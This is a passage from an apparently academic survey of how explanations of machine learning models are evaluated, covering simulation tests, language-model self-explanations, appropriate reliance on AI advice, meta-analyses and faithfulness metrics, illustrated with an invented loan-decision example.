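In the test, participants had to place each of six applicants in one of five risk ranges, and twice had to pick the applicant with the highest or lowest risk from a group of three. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both groups had learned something, but much less than their ratings implied.

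People who lower their rating after a poor test result may only be responding to the result. The drop after the writing task is better evidence of an illusion, because nobody had yet told the participants anything new. That drop was clear only in the moderated group, which averaged 11 minutes on the task, compared with 7 for the online group. Writing an explanation may therefore correct overconfidence only in people who make an effort. The researchers did not give the test before showing the Shapley values, so the study cannot establish whether the values improved anyone's predictions. It suggests that researchers who ask people how well they understand an explanation straight after showing it will get ratings that are too high.

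Six participants thought aloud as they worked. All of them noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some generalized from a few striking cases, concluding, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked other features that had contributed.

### Simulation tests

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its outputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of this in 2017. In *forward simulation*, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In the loan example, they might predict what the lender will decide about a new applicant with a high debt and a missed payment. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. For example, they might read the refusal letter and predict what the lender would have decided if the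 debt had been modest.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation includes the surrogate's predicted probability, so people who see the explanation of the case they have to predict can read off the answer. People who are good at the task may also score well by solving it themselves and assuming that the model is right too. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They explained some cases and tested people on others, and they balanced the test between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanations.

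Thirty-two undergraduates made more than 2,100 predictions about the output of two models, one that classified film reviews and another that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. Of the five explanation methods tested, LIME raised their accuracy on the census data by 11 points, from an average of 71 per cent. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 10 points, from 63 per cent. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect, and with 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one would look successful by chance on average. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

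Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), varied the model instead of the method of explanation. They used two models of apartment prices, one with two features and one with eight, and either showed or hid how the models worked. People predicted the model's output best when it had two features and they could see how it worked. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, at least for very small ones.

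### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Language models explain themselves in sentences, which often imply answers to other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into two measures. They take an explanation, generate related questions, and keep those to which the explanation implies an answer. Then

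precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Suppose the lender writes, "We decline anyone with at least two faults." This implies that, besides the applicant, the lender would decline anyone with any of the three pairs of faults. The lender declines only one of these pairs, so the precision is 1/3. If similarity is the share of entries on which two applications match, any two of the three cases have a similarity of 1/3, and the generality is 2/3. "We decline anyone with a low income and a high debt" has a precision of 1 but covers only one other case.

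Chen and colleagues measured a precision of about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, where guessing would give 50. In one case, GPT-4's answer was that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but its later answer was that pork belly was not hard to find. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01), although the raters agreed moderately well about plausibility (0.39). Training a model to give explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make the model easier to predict.

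These measures are harder to apply to longer outputs, since nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, divided each explanation into small pieces of information and counted how many appeared in the model's output for a similar input. With human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that models describe a skill, such as summarising, more reliably than they describe their use of medical knowledge, where a small change in the symptoms can change the advice. The comparison is rough because it rests on three student annotators per task, and the program that divided up the explanations did so correctly for only 57 per cent of the medical ones. Even without an explanation,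 most readers would also expect a news summary to mention the main event.

Measuring how much an explanation helps requires knowing how well people predict without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first from its answer to a related question and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 61 to 63 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain of 2 percentage points is small, and confidence rose out of proportion to it. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

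Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report better results, though with AI models as the predictors. They asked 18 language models to classify cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points. Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

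normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

By this measure, the explanations achieved 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. However, 5 to 15 per cent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But when the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men.

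The formula gives a negative gain for the applicant who adds up Shapley values. Without any explanation, an optimistic applicant might assume that repairing any fault would be enough, and would be right in two cases out of three. With the Shapley values, the same applicant is right in one case out of three, so the normalised gain is (1/3 − 2/3) / (1 − 2/3) = −1.

### Attributions in words

Because readers misuse bare numbers, some researchers turn attributions into text. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik argues for combining SHAP charts with written narratives, because even machine learning experts have trouble interpreting the charts. Martens and colleagues used a language model to write short stories from SHAP values. Most of the laypeople they surveyed found the stories convincing. The stories also helped people summarise the model's decisions more accurately, but neither result establishes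 that readers could predict the model's next decision.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attributions expressed in words with explanations the models wrote themselves. Three small language models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions.

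| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| Quotation of the most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 2 |
| Most influential words, quoted alone | −1 to 1 |

The reworded attributions were more fluent but much less useful than direct quotations, perhaps because the rewording dropped details that the predictor could have used. Similarly, a loan narrative such as "Your income, your debt and your missed payment each added 20 points" reads well but can lead readers to make the same mistake as the numbers do. A helpful narrative would add that a low income and a high debt count extra when they occur together. A language model given only the Shapley values would have to guess this.

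### Why the results differ

Reported gains range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, partly because researchers choose different test cases. The applicant who adds up Shapley values predicts five of the seven other rows of the loan table correctly, but only one of the three rows that a single repair would lead to. A researcher who drew cases from the whole table would therefore rate the explanation higher than one who tested only the most likely next steps. Results for real models also vary with the test cases. In Mayne's study, the normalised gain was 43 per cent for diabetes and 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. In Hong and Roth's experiment with people, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the new question added background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question.

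The choice of cases also affects attempts to improve explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded language models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. When the alteration removed a planted hint, the training worked very well. On one dataset, the predictor went from detecting 12 per cent of influential hints to detecting 87 per cent, with few false alarms. On more varied questions, which the researchers had filtered to include only those where the model's behaviour would surprise the predictor, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it improved just as much without reading the reasoning, because the training had made the model's answers more consistent.

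A reader may also know the answer already. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that researchers can't easily ensure that people predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. Measuring accuracy without the explanation solves part of this, but an explanation can also help by giving information about the task instead of the model. Hong and Roth checked this by giving the predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 added 24 points when the predictor had to predict Llama 3, and 18 on average for the other two models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained. Most of the gain came from information that any competent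 model could have supplied, though the lost tenth is some evidence for the privileged access that Karvonen and colleagues failed to find.

An applicant who correctly predicts the lender's decisions has no reason to care whether the letter taught them about this lender or about lending in general. But a regulator who wants to know whether the letter describes this lender's model can count accurate predictions as evidence only if people would have predicted less accurately from an explanation of another model.

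AI predictors may also be poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, explanations improved the accuracy of AI judges by 15 to 32 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. Scoring may explain part of this gap, because the AI judges could decline to guess and people could not. But on the questions that both answered, the judges' predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, and coin tosses would match half the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Limpijankit and colleagues found much the same for GPT-4 Turbo. However, annotators in those studies only had to decide what an explanation implied or whether a detail appeared in a text. A person trying to predict a model also forgets, skims, and relies on hunches. Gains with AI predictors are therefore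 good evidence that an explanation contains useful information, but weak evidence that people will use it.

### Prediction and understanding

If understanding is an ability, as Leue and colleagues propose, someone who can predict the lender's decisions understands them to that extent. But one applicant may predict correctly after working out the lender's rule, and another after memorising the eight rows. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by asking about a different cutoff, which requires a structural mental model, but not by asking about the present decisions. They can also ask people to explain their predictions, as Muramatsu and Pratt did in their study of web search.

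A person may predict badly for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Mayne and colleagues calculated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would still reach a normalised gain of only 78 per cent, because a language model's output is partly random. A model may also be too complex to predict. Chromik and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to predict complex models correctly. They want explanation systems to reveal irregularities in a model's behaviour, even if this makes the model look less simple.

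For such models, a more realistic aim is for people to know which of their predictions to trust. An applicant who is sure only that repairing the payment record won't be enough can ask the lender about the debt before paying it off. The applicant who has added up the Shapley values is equally sure of all three predictions, so they see no reason to ask.

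## Whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer, unlike an applicant, can often overrule the lender's model. The officer sees the model's recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and then approves or declines the loan. Being able to predict the model is of limited use to the officer, who needs to know whether its recommendation is right in this case. Even a faithful explanation may not help with that. If it lists low income and high debt as the reasons for declining, the officer can check both entries and may find that the debt belongs to someone else. But the officer won't learn from the explanation that the applicant is about to start a well-paid job.

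### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It differs from *trust*, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is how often a person follows the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may trust a system without assessing its advice, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. People's self-reports also predict their behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on an AI system explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations.

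Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure appropriate reliance with two rates. Each person first decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again.

switching rate = (cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched to it) / (all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

resisting rate = (cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person resisted it) / (all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

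These rates are called *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. Both exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes, those cases do not clearly show whether the person relied on the model.

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 100 past loans. A decision counts as correct if the officer approves a borrower who repaid or declines one who defaulted. Two groups of officers make the same initial decisions, which differ from the model's advice on 60 of the loans. The model is right about 40 of these. One group then sees only the advice, and the other also sees explanations.

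| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Followed the model | 38 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Final decision correct | 42 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

With explanations, the officers follow the model in 10 more cases. This corrects 6 decisions but introduces 4 new mistakes, so they make only 2 more correct decisions overall. Researchers would therefore report a large effect if they measured only reliance and almost none if they measured only accuracy.

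The result also depends on how good the advice is. If the model had been right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, the same change in the two rates would have reduced correct decisions from 39 to 34. An explanation that simply makes people follow advice more often will therefore look helpful in a test with a good model and harmful with a poor one.

### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because experiments measure performance in different ways, the analyst usually divides each difference between groups by the standard deviation among participants, which gives a *standardised mean difference*. In an experiment on car prices by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026), participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 equals about one percentage point.

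*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options, as a loan officer does.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice and advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
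| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The first row is weak evidence about explanations, because the people who received them also received the model's answer. The second row isolates what the explanation adds, which would be about one percentage point in the car experiment. Even this may be too high, because the largest gains came from studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups. In the most careful studies, the gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

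*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, put the added value of explanations at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's larger collection of studies gives a narrower interval but nearly the same estimate. Effects vary widely around the average, however. In the 2022 analysis, the plausible range for the true effect in a new study was −0.59 to 0.74, so a particular explanation might do considerable good or harm.

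The type of explanation does not account for this variation. Haag found gains of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) set a higher standard. They compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and call an advantage over both *synergy*. Across 106 experiments, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

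Whether the person or the AI was better at the task did matter. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used one design for several tasks. People were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, explanations may be least useful to people who are bad at the task, even though they most need advice.

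Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. In October 2026, it showed people working with AI performing 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. However, this compares different experiments, which may also differ in their tasks, participants and models. Haag's result, which seems to conflict with this one, is better evidence of what explanations contribute because it compares people with and without explanations in the same experiments.

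### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these averages underestimate what people can do with an explanation. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 decisions, without practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to discover which explanations accompany bad advice.

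In the August 2026 version of the reanalysis, synergy was −0.31 when people received explanations without feedback (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11) and 0.30 when they received both (−0.18 to 0.48). The second estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero, so it does not establish that explanations with feedback produce synergy. The evidence that feedback is associated with higher synergy when people receive explanations is somewhat stronger, with an estimated difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

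Berger and colleagues warn that their findings are correlational. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for another reason. Feedback alone may also not be enough. In a later experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve their accuracy. But each person made only 20 decisions after 6 for practice, which may be too few to learn from.

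Even if feedback works, lenders would struggle to provide it. An officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The lender could instead train its officers on old loans, as in the test of 100, but these would include only people it had approved.

### More reliance without better judgement

Experiments that separate right advice from wrong advice show why the average gain is so small. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on book reviews, beer reviews and questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 experiment with 200 people had a slightly better outcome. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that explanations affected how often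 people switched to correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice.

The real study closest to the invented loan test is *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Explanations that included examples raised the switching rate by between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent compared with explanations based on features alone. They also lowered the resisting rate by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. The intervals are too wide to tell which effect was larger.

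Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and its advice was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, mostly because they followed correct advice more often.

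The experiment also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Participants became more willing to follow the advice when these two assessments agreed, but did not change their decisions when they disagreed. They treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate in both cases. A loan officer who sees three explanation methods all point to high debt could make the same mistake, since the methods may agree about what the model used even when the model is wrong about the borrower.

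Fluent explanations do not necessarily improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict, with advice from GPT-4o, either whether a student passed a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw a narrative explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People relied more on the predictions when they saw narratives, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral ones, perhaps because people found the most persuasive style unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

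Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, revealed the answer and the explanation one at a time to separate their effects. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern, and their pay depended on how many they got right.

| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0 | 3.66 |
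| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8 | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8 | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. Hong and Roth similarly found that when people predicted a model's answers, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

The same researchers found an exception with LSAT questions. They split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave them AI advice that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, while those who also read an explanation by a language model got 72.5 per cent.

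| LSAT group | Agreed with correct advice (%) | Found the right answer when the advice was wrong (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Here the language model's explanations improved both kinds of decision, which people could not have achieved just by relying on the advice more. With the explanations, people also scored above the 60 per cent they would have got by always accepting the advice. The groups were small, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result still shows that an explanation can help people tell good advice from bad, though this seldom happens.

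### Proposed mechanisms

People may not check a model's advice because checking takes effort. Suppose the advice is wrong in one case in five because of errors in the applicant's file, and an officer needs ten minutes to check the whole file. The officer will spend 50 minutes for each error found. If an explanation points to the two entries that decided the case and reduces the check to two minutes, the officer will spend ten minutes per error, and checking becomes worthwhile for more officers. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2023 with people who used an AI's advice to find the exit of a maze. *Over-reliance*, or accepting wrong advice, depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake.

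The later experiments suggest that effort is only part of the problem. Marusich and colleagues displayed their narratives word by word so that people would read them, and Cohen and colleagues paid for correct answers. Neither the narratives nor the puzzle explanations improved accuracy. If checking still took too much effort, most of that effort must have gone into establishing whether the explanation was right rather than reading it.

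The second proposal is that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. A person can check a step in a maze by looking at the walls, but can't check from a short description whether a student passed a course. Car prices are like the student case, because a reader can confirm that a car has high mileage without learning what the car is worth. The LSAT results also fit the proposal, because a reader can compare an argument with the text of the question.

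Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, come closest to testing verifiability directly. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers attributed to a fictional language model, with or without explanations (supporting details) and clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and these contradictions occurred naturally rather than being assigned at random.

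Verifiability doesn't explain all the results. The LSAT experiment took its expert explanations from Bansal's study, and they helped much less than the language model's, even though readers could compare both kinds with the question. Anyone who judges verifiability after seeing the results can also easily fit the theory to them. In a stronger test, people would rate how easy each explanation was to check before researchers measured its effect on decisions.

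If explanations improve decisions by letting people verify the answer, faithfulness is less important for decisions than for understanding the model. The explanations in the LSAT and factual-question experiments were reasons for an answer, not accounts of how the model reached it. A sound argument for the right LSAT answer helps the reader even if the model guessed. But no argument can prove that a borrower will repay, so the loan officer mostly needs to know which entries the model used, and an unfaithful explanation would lead them to check the wrong ones.

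*Cognitive forcing* makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by requiring people to decide before they see it. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance but demanded more effort. Whether it improves decisions depends on whether people more often accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. In their own experiment, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so making them more sceptical in general would probably have lowered their accuracy. Forcing could also lower accuracy in the loan test. If it returned the officers who saw explanations to the rates of those who didn't, they would resist more wrong advice but make 2 fewer correct decisions.

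To measure the two rates, researchers usually ask for a decision before they show the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 used this sequence. Outside the laboratory, an officer who sees the advice as soon as the file opens may never form an independent judgement. The experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance in ordinary work.

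Haag's preferred account is *cognitive fit*, the theory that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. An officer checking a file needs to know which entries led to the advice, while one telling an applicant what to change needs a counterfactual. The same type of explanation could then help in one experiment and hinder in another, which would explain why no type does better on average. The difference between Cohen's puzzles and LSAT questions is also compatible with the theory. But Haag did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task, so the meta-analysis does not test the theory. Its results are equally compatible with every type of explanation having little effect.

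### How the experiments define a good decision

Many of these studies conclude that people rely on AI irrationally. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this conclusion requires comparing people's decisions with what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice, of which 39 found fault with people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

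Their example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of a flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the AI's confidence. They know that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure refers to. Participants who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions. The researchers report that explanations cause over-reliance, but they have no basis for saying how much reliance would have been right, because a rational participant could not have worked out the probability of a delay from this information.

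Hullman and colleagues also distinguish a good decision from a good outcome. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if it stays dry. In lending, suppose the lender earns g on a loan that the borrower repays and loses l on one that defaults. If the risk of default is p, approving the loan is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · g > p · l, or equivalently p < g / (g + l)

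The 42 per cent line would suit a lender that loses about 1.4 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. For that lender, approving an applicant with a 40 per cent risk is always the right decision, even though 40 per cent of such borrowers will default. In the invented test of 100 loans, each of those defaults would count as an error by the officer. A fairer test would compare the officer's decisions with the best ones possible given the information in the file.

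Once researchers have defined the best decision, they can ask where people lose accuracy. Hullman and colleagues list four sources of error, apart from misunderstanding the task itself. A loan officer may start with a wrong idea of how common defaults are, misread the advice or its explanation, change their mind too little or too much in response, or estimate the risk correctly but choose badly. An explanation might reduce misreading but make the officer's over- or underreaction worse, and neither effect would be visible in a single accuracy figure.

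The criticism also applies to the resisting rate. Suppose the officers know that the model is right in 40 of every 60 disagreements but cannot tell which 40. Their best policy is to follow it every time, which gives them 40 correct decisions instead of 20. Their resisting rate would then be zero, and a researcher might accuse them of over-reliance even though they had reasoned well. A low resisting rate is evidence of poor judgement only if the officers had information that could have shown them which advice was wrong.

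Hullman's objection weakens claims about human irrationality more than it weakens the finding that explanations add little. When two groups have the same gaps in their information and only one receives explanations, the difference in their accuracy still measures what the explanations contributed in that setting. Poor information also can't fully account for the disappointing results. Cohen and colleagues told people solving visual puzzles that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants could have expected to do far better by accepting all its answers, but they reached only 49.8 per cent accuracy after seeing them, and the explanations did not lead them to use the advice better.

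## How the quality of explanations is measured

Even if explanations help loan officers make better decisions, they may not describe the lender's model correctly, and applicants may not understand them. The letter citing the missed payment is short, clear and believable, but it gives the wrong reason for the decision, so whether it counts as a good explanation depends on what the lender measures.

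### Three levels and twelve properties

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In *application-grounded* tests, the intended users do the real task, such as loan officers deciding real applications. In *human-grounded* tests, people do a simplified task, such as online volunteers predicting the lender's decisions. In *functionally grounded* tests, a program calculates a proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and no people take part.

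Tests without people depend on earlier tests with people. For example, a lender can justify shortening its letters to make them easier to understand only if someone has tested short letters on readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend tests without people mainly for types of explanation that have already done well in tests with people, and for methods that are not yet developed enough to try on anyone. To learn which simpler tests predict success in real use, they propose a large table of results, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Filling it would take a lot of work, since every entry needs its own experiment.

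A different question is which qualities to test. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve.

| Property | Question | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? | Blaming the missed payment for the refusal is not |
| Completeness | How much of the model does it cover? | The table covers everything, a single counterfactual very little |
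| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Two runs of LIME on one application may differ |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | An extra €10 of debt shouldn't change the reasons if it hardly changes the score |
| Contrastivity | Does it explain this outcome rather than another? | Why "declined" and not "approved" |
| Covariate complexity | Are its features and their combinations understandable? | "Debt" is, "leverage" may not be |
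| Compactness | Is it short? | One sentence or a page of charts |
| Composition | Are the format and order clear? | Text, table or chart |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? | "This estimate could be off by 2 points" |
| Context | Does it suit the person's needs? | Applicants need changes they can make |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the person already believes? | A missed payment is a familiar reason |
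| Controllability | Can the person question or correct it? | The applicant can ask about paying off the debt |

In this list, correctness means faithfulness and coherence means plausibility. The properties aren't weighted, so the list can't be used to rank two explanations when each is better on some properties. It is more useful for showing what researchers have left out. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked reasonable, and most of the papers that measured anything covered only one or two properties. Some recent work covers more, such as *EXCODER* (2026), which draws on the list to test explanations of time series classifications for correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. However, it measures coherence by whether explanation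 methods agree with one another, which doesn't involve a reader's beliefs.

### Explainer and model

A *deletion test* checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest really have the most effect. The researcher removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and records the model's output f each time. A steep early fall suggests a good ranking. For an input x with n features, one way to summarise the curve is

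average fall = (1/n) Σ [ f(x) − f(xₖ) ]

where xₖ is the input without its k top-ranked features and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. An *insertion test* starts with no features, adds them in the same order and records the average rise. Higher figures are better in both tests.

In the loan example, removing a fault means replacing it with the normal value. The table shows the results of both tests for three rankings of the applicant's faults, first using the score and then the decision, where a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

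| Ranking | Score: deletion | Score: insertion | Decision: deletion | Decision: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, L, D | 43.3 | 36.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| L, D, M | 43.3 | 36.7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| L, M, D | 46.7 | 33.3 | 1 | 0.33 |

When the tests are run on the score, putting the missed payment first does exactly as well as putting it last. The ranking that does better in the deletion test does worse in the insertion test, because low income and high debt add 20 points only when both are present. Removing either one therefore takes away all 20 points, and adding only one brings in none of them. When the tests are run on the decision, the ranking that puts income and debt first is the best or joint best in both. A researcher who wants to check an explanation of the refusal therefore has to run the test on the refusal. Nauta and colleagues also advise comparing the result with a random ranking.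 For deletion on the score, the average over all six orders is 44.4, so the ranking that best explains the decision does slightly worse than chance.

The main weakness of these tests, which Shapley calculations share, is that the altered inputs may be unlike any real case. The output may then change because the input is strange, not because the feature mattered. Some researchers also delete the features from the training data and retrain the model, but this tests a new model instead of the one that needs explaining. Others replace the deleted features with realistic values, but the shape of a patch removed from an image can still reveal what was in it.

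Researchers usually judge a surrogate by how often its predictions match the model's. Many papers call this fidelity, but Nauta and colleagues stress, as Rudin does, that a surrogate can agree with the model without explaining it correctly. Other papers compare how accurately the surrogate and the model predict real outcomes. This is even less informative, because if each is right about 90 per cent of borrowers, they could still disagree about as many as 20 per cent.

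Stability tests change an input slightly, check that the model's output stays nearly the same, and compare the two explanations, for example by counting how many top features they share. A program that gave a missed payment as the reason for every loan refusal would be stable even when that reason was wrong, so stability is useful only alongside a test of correctness.

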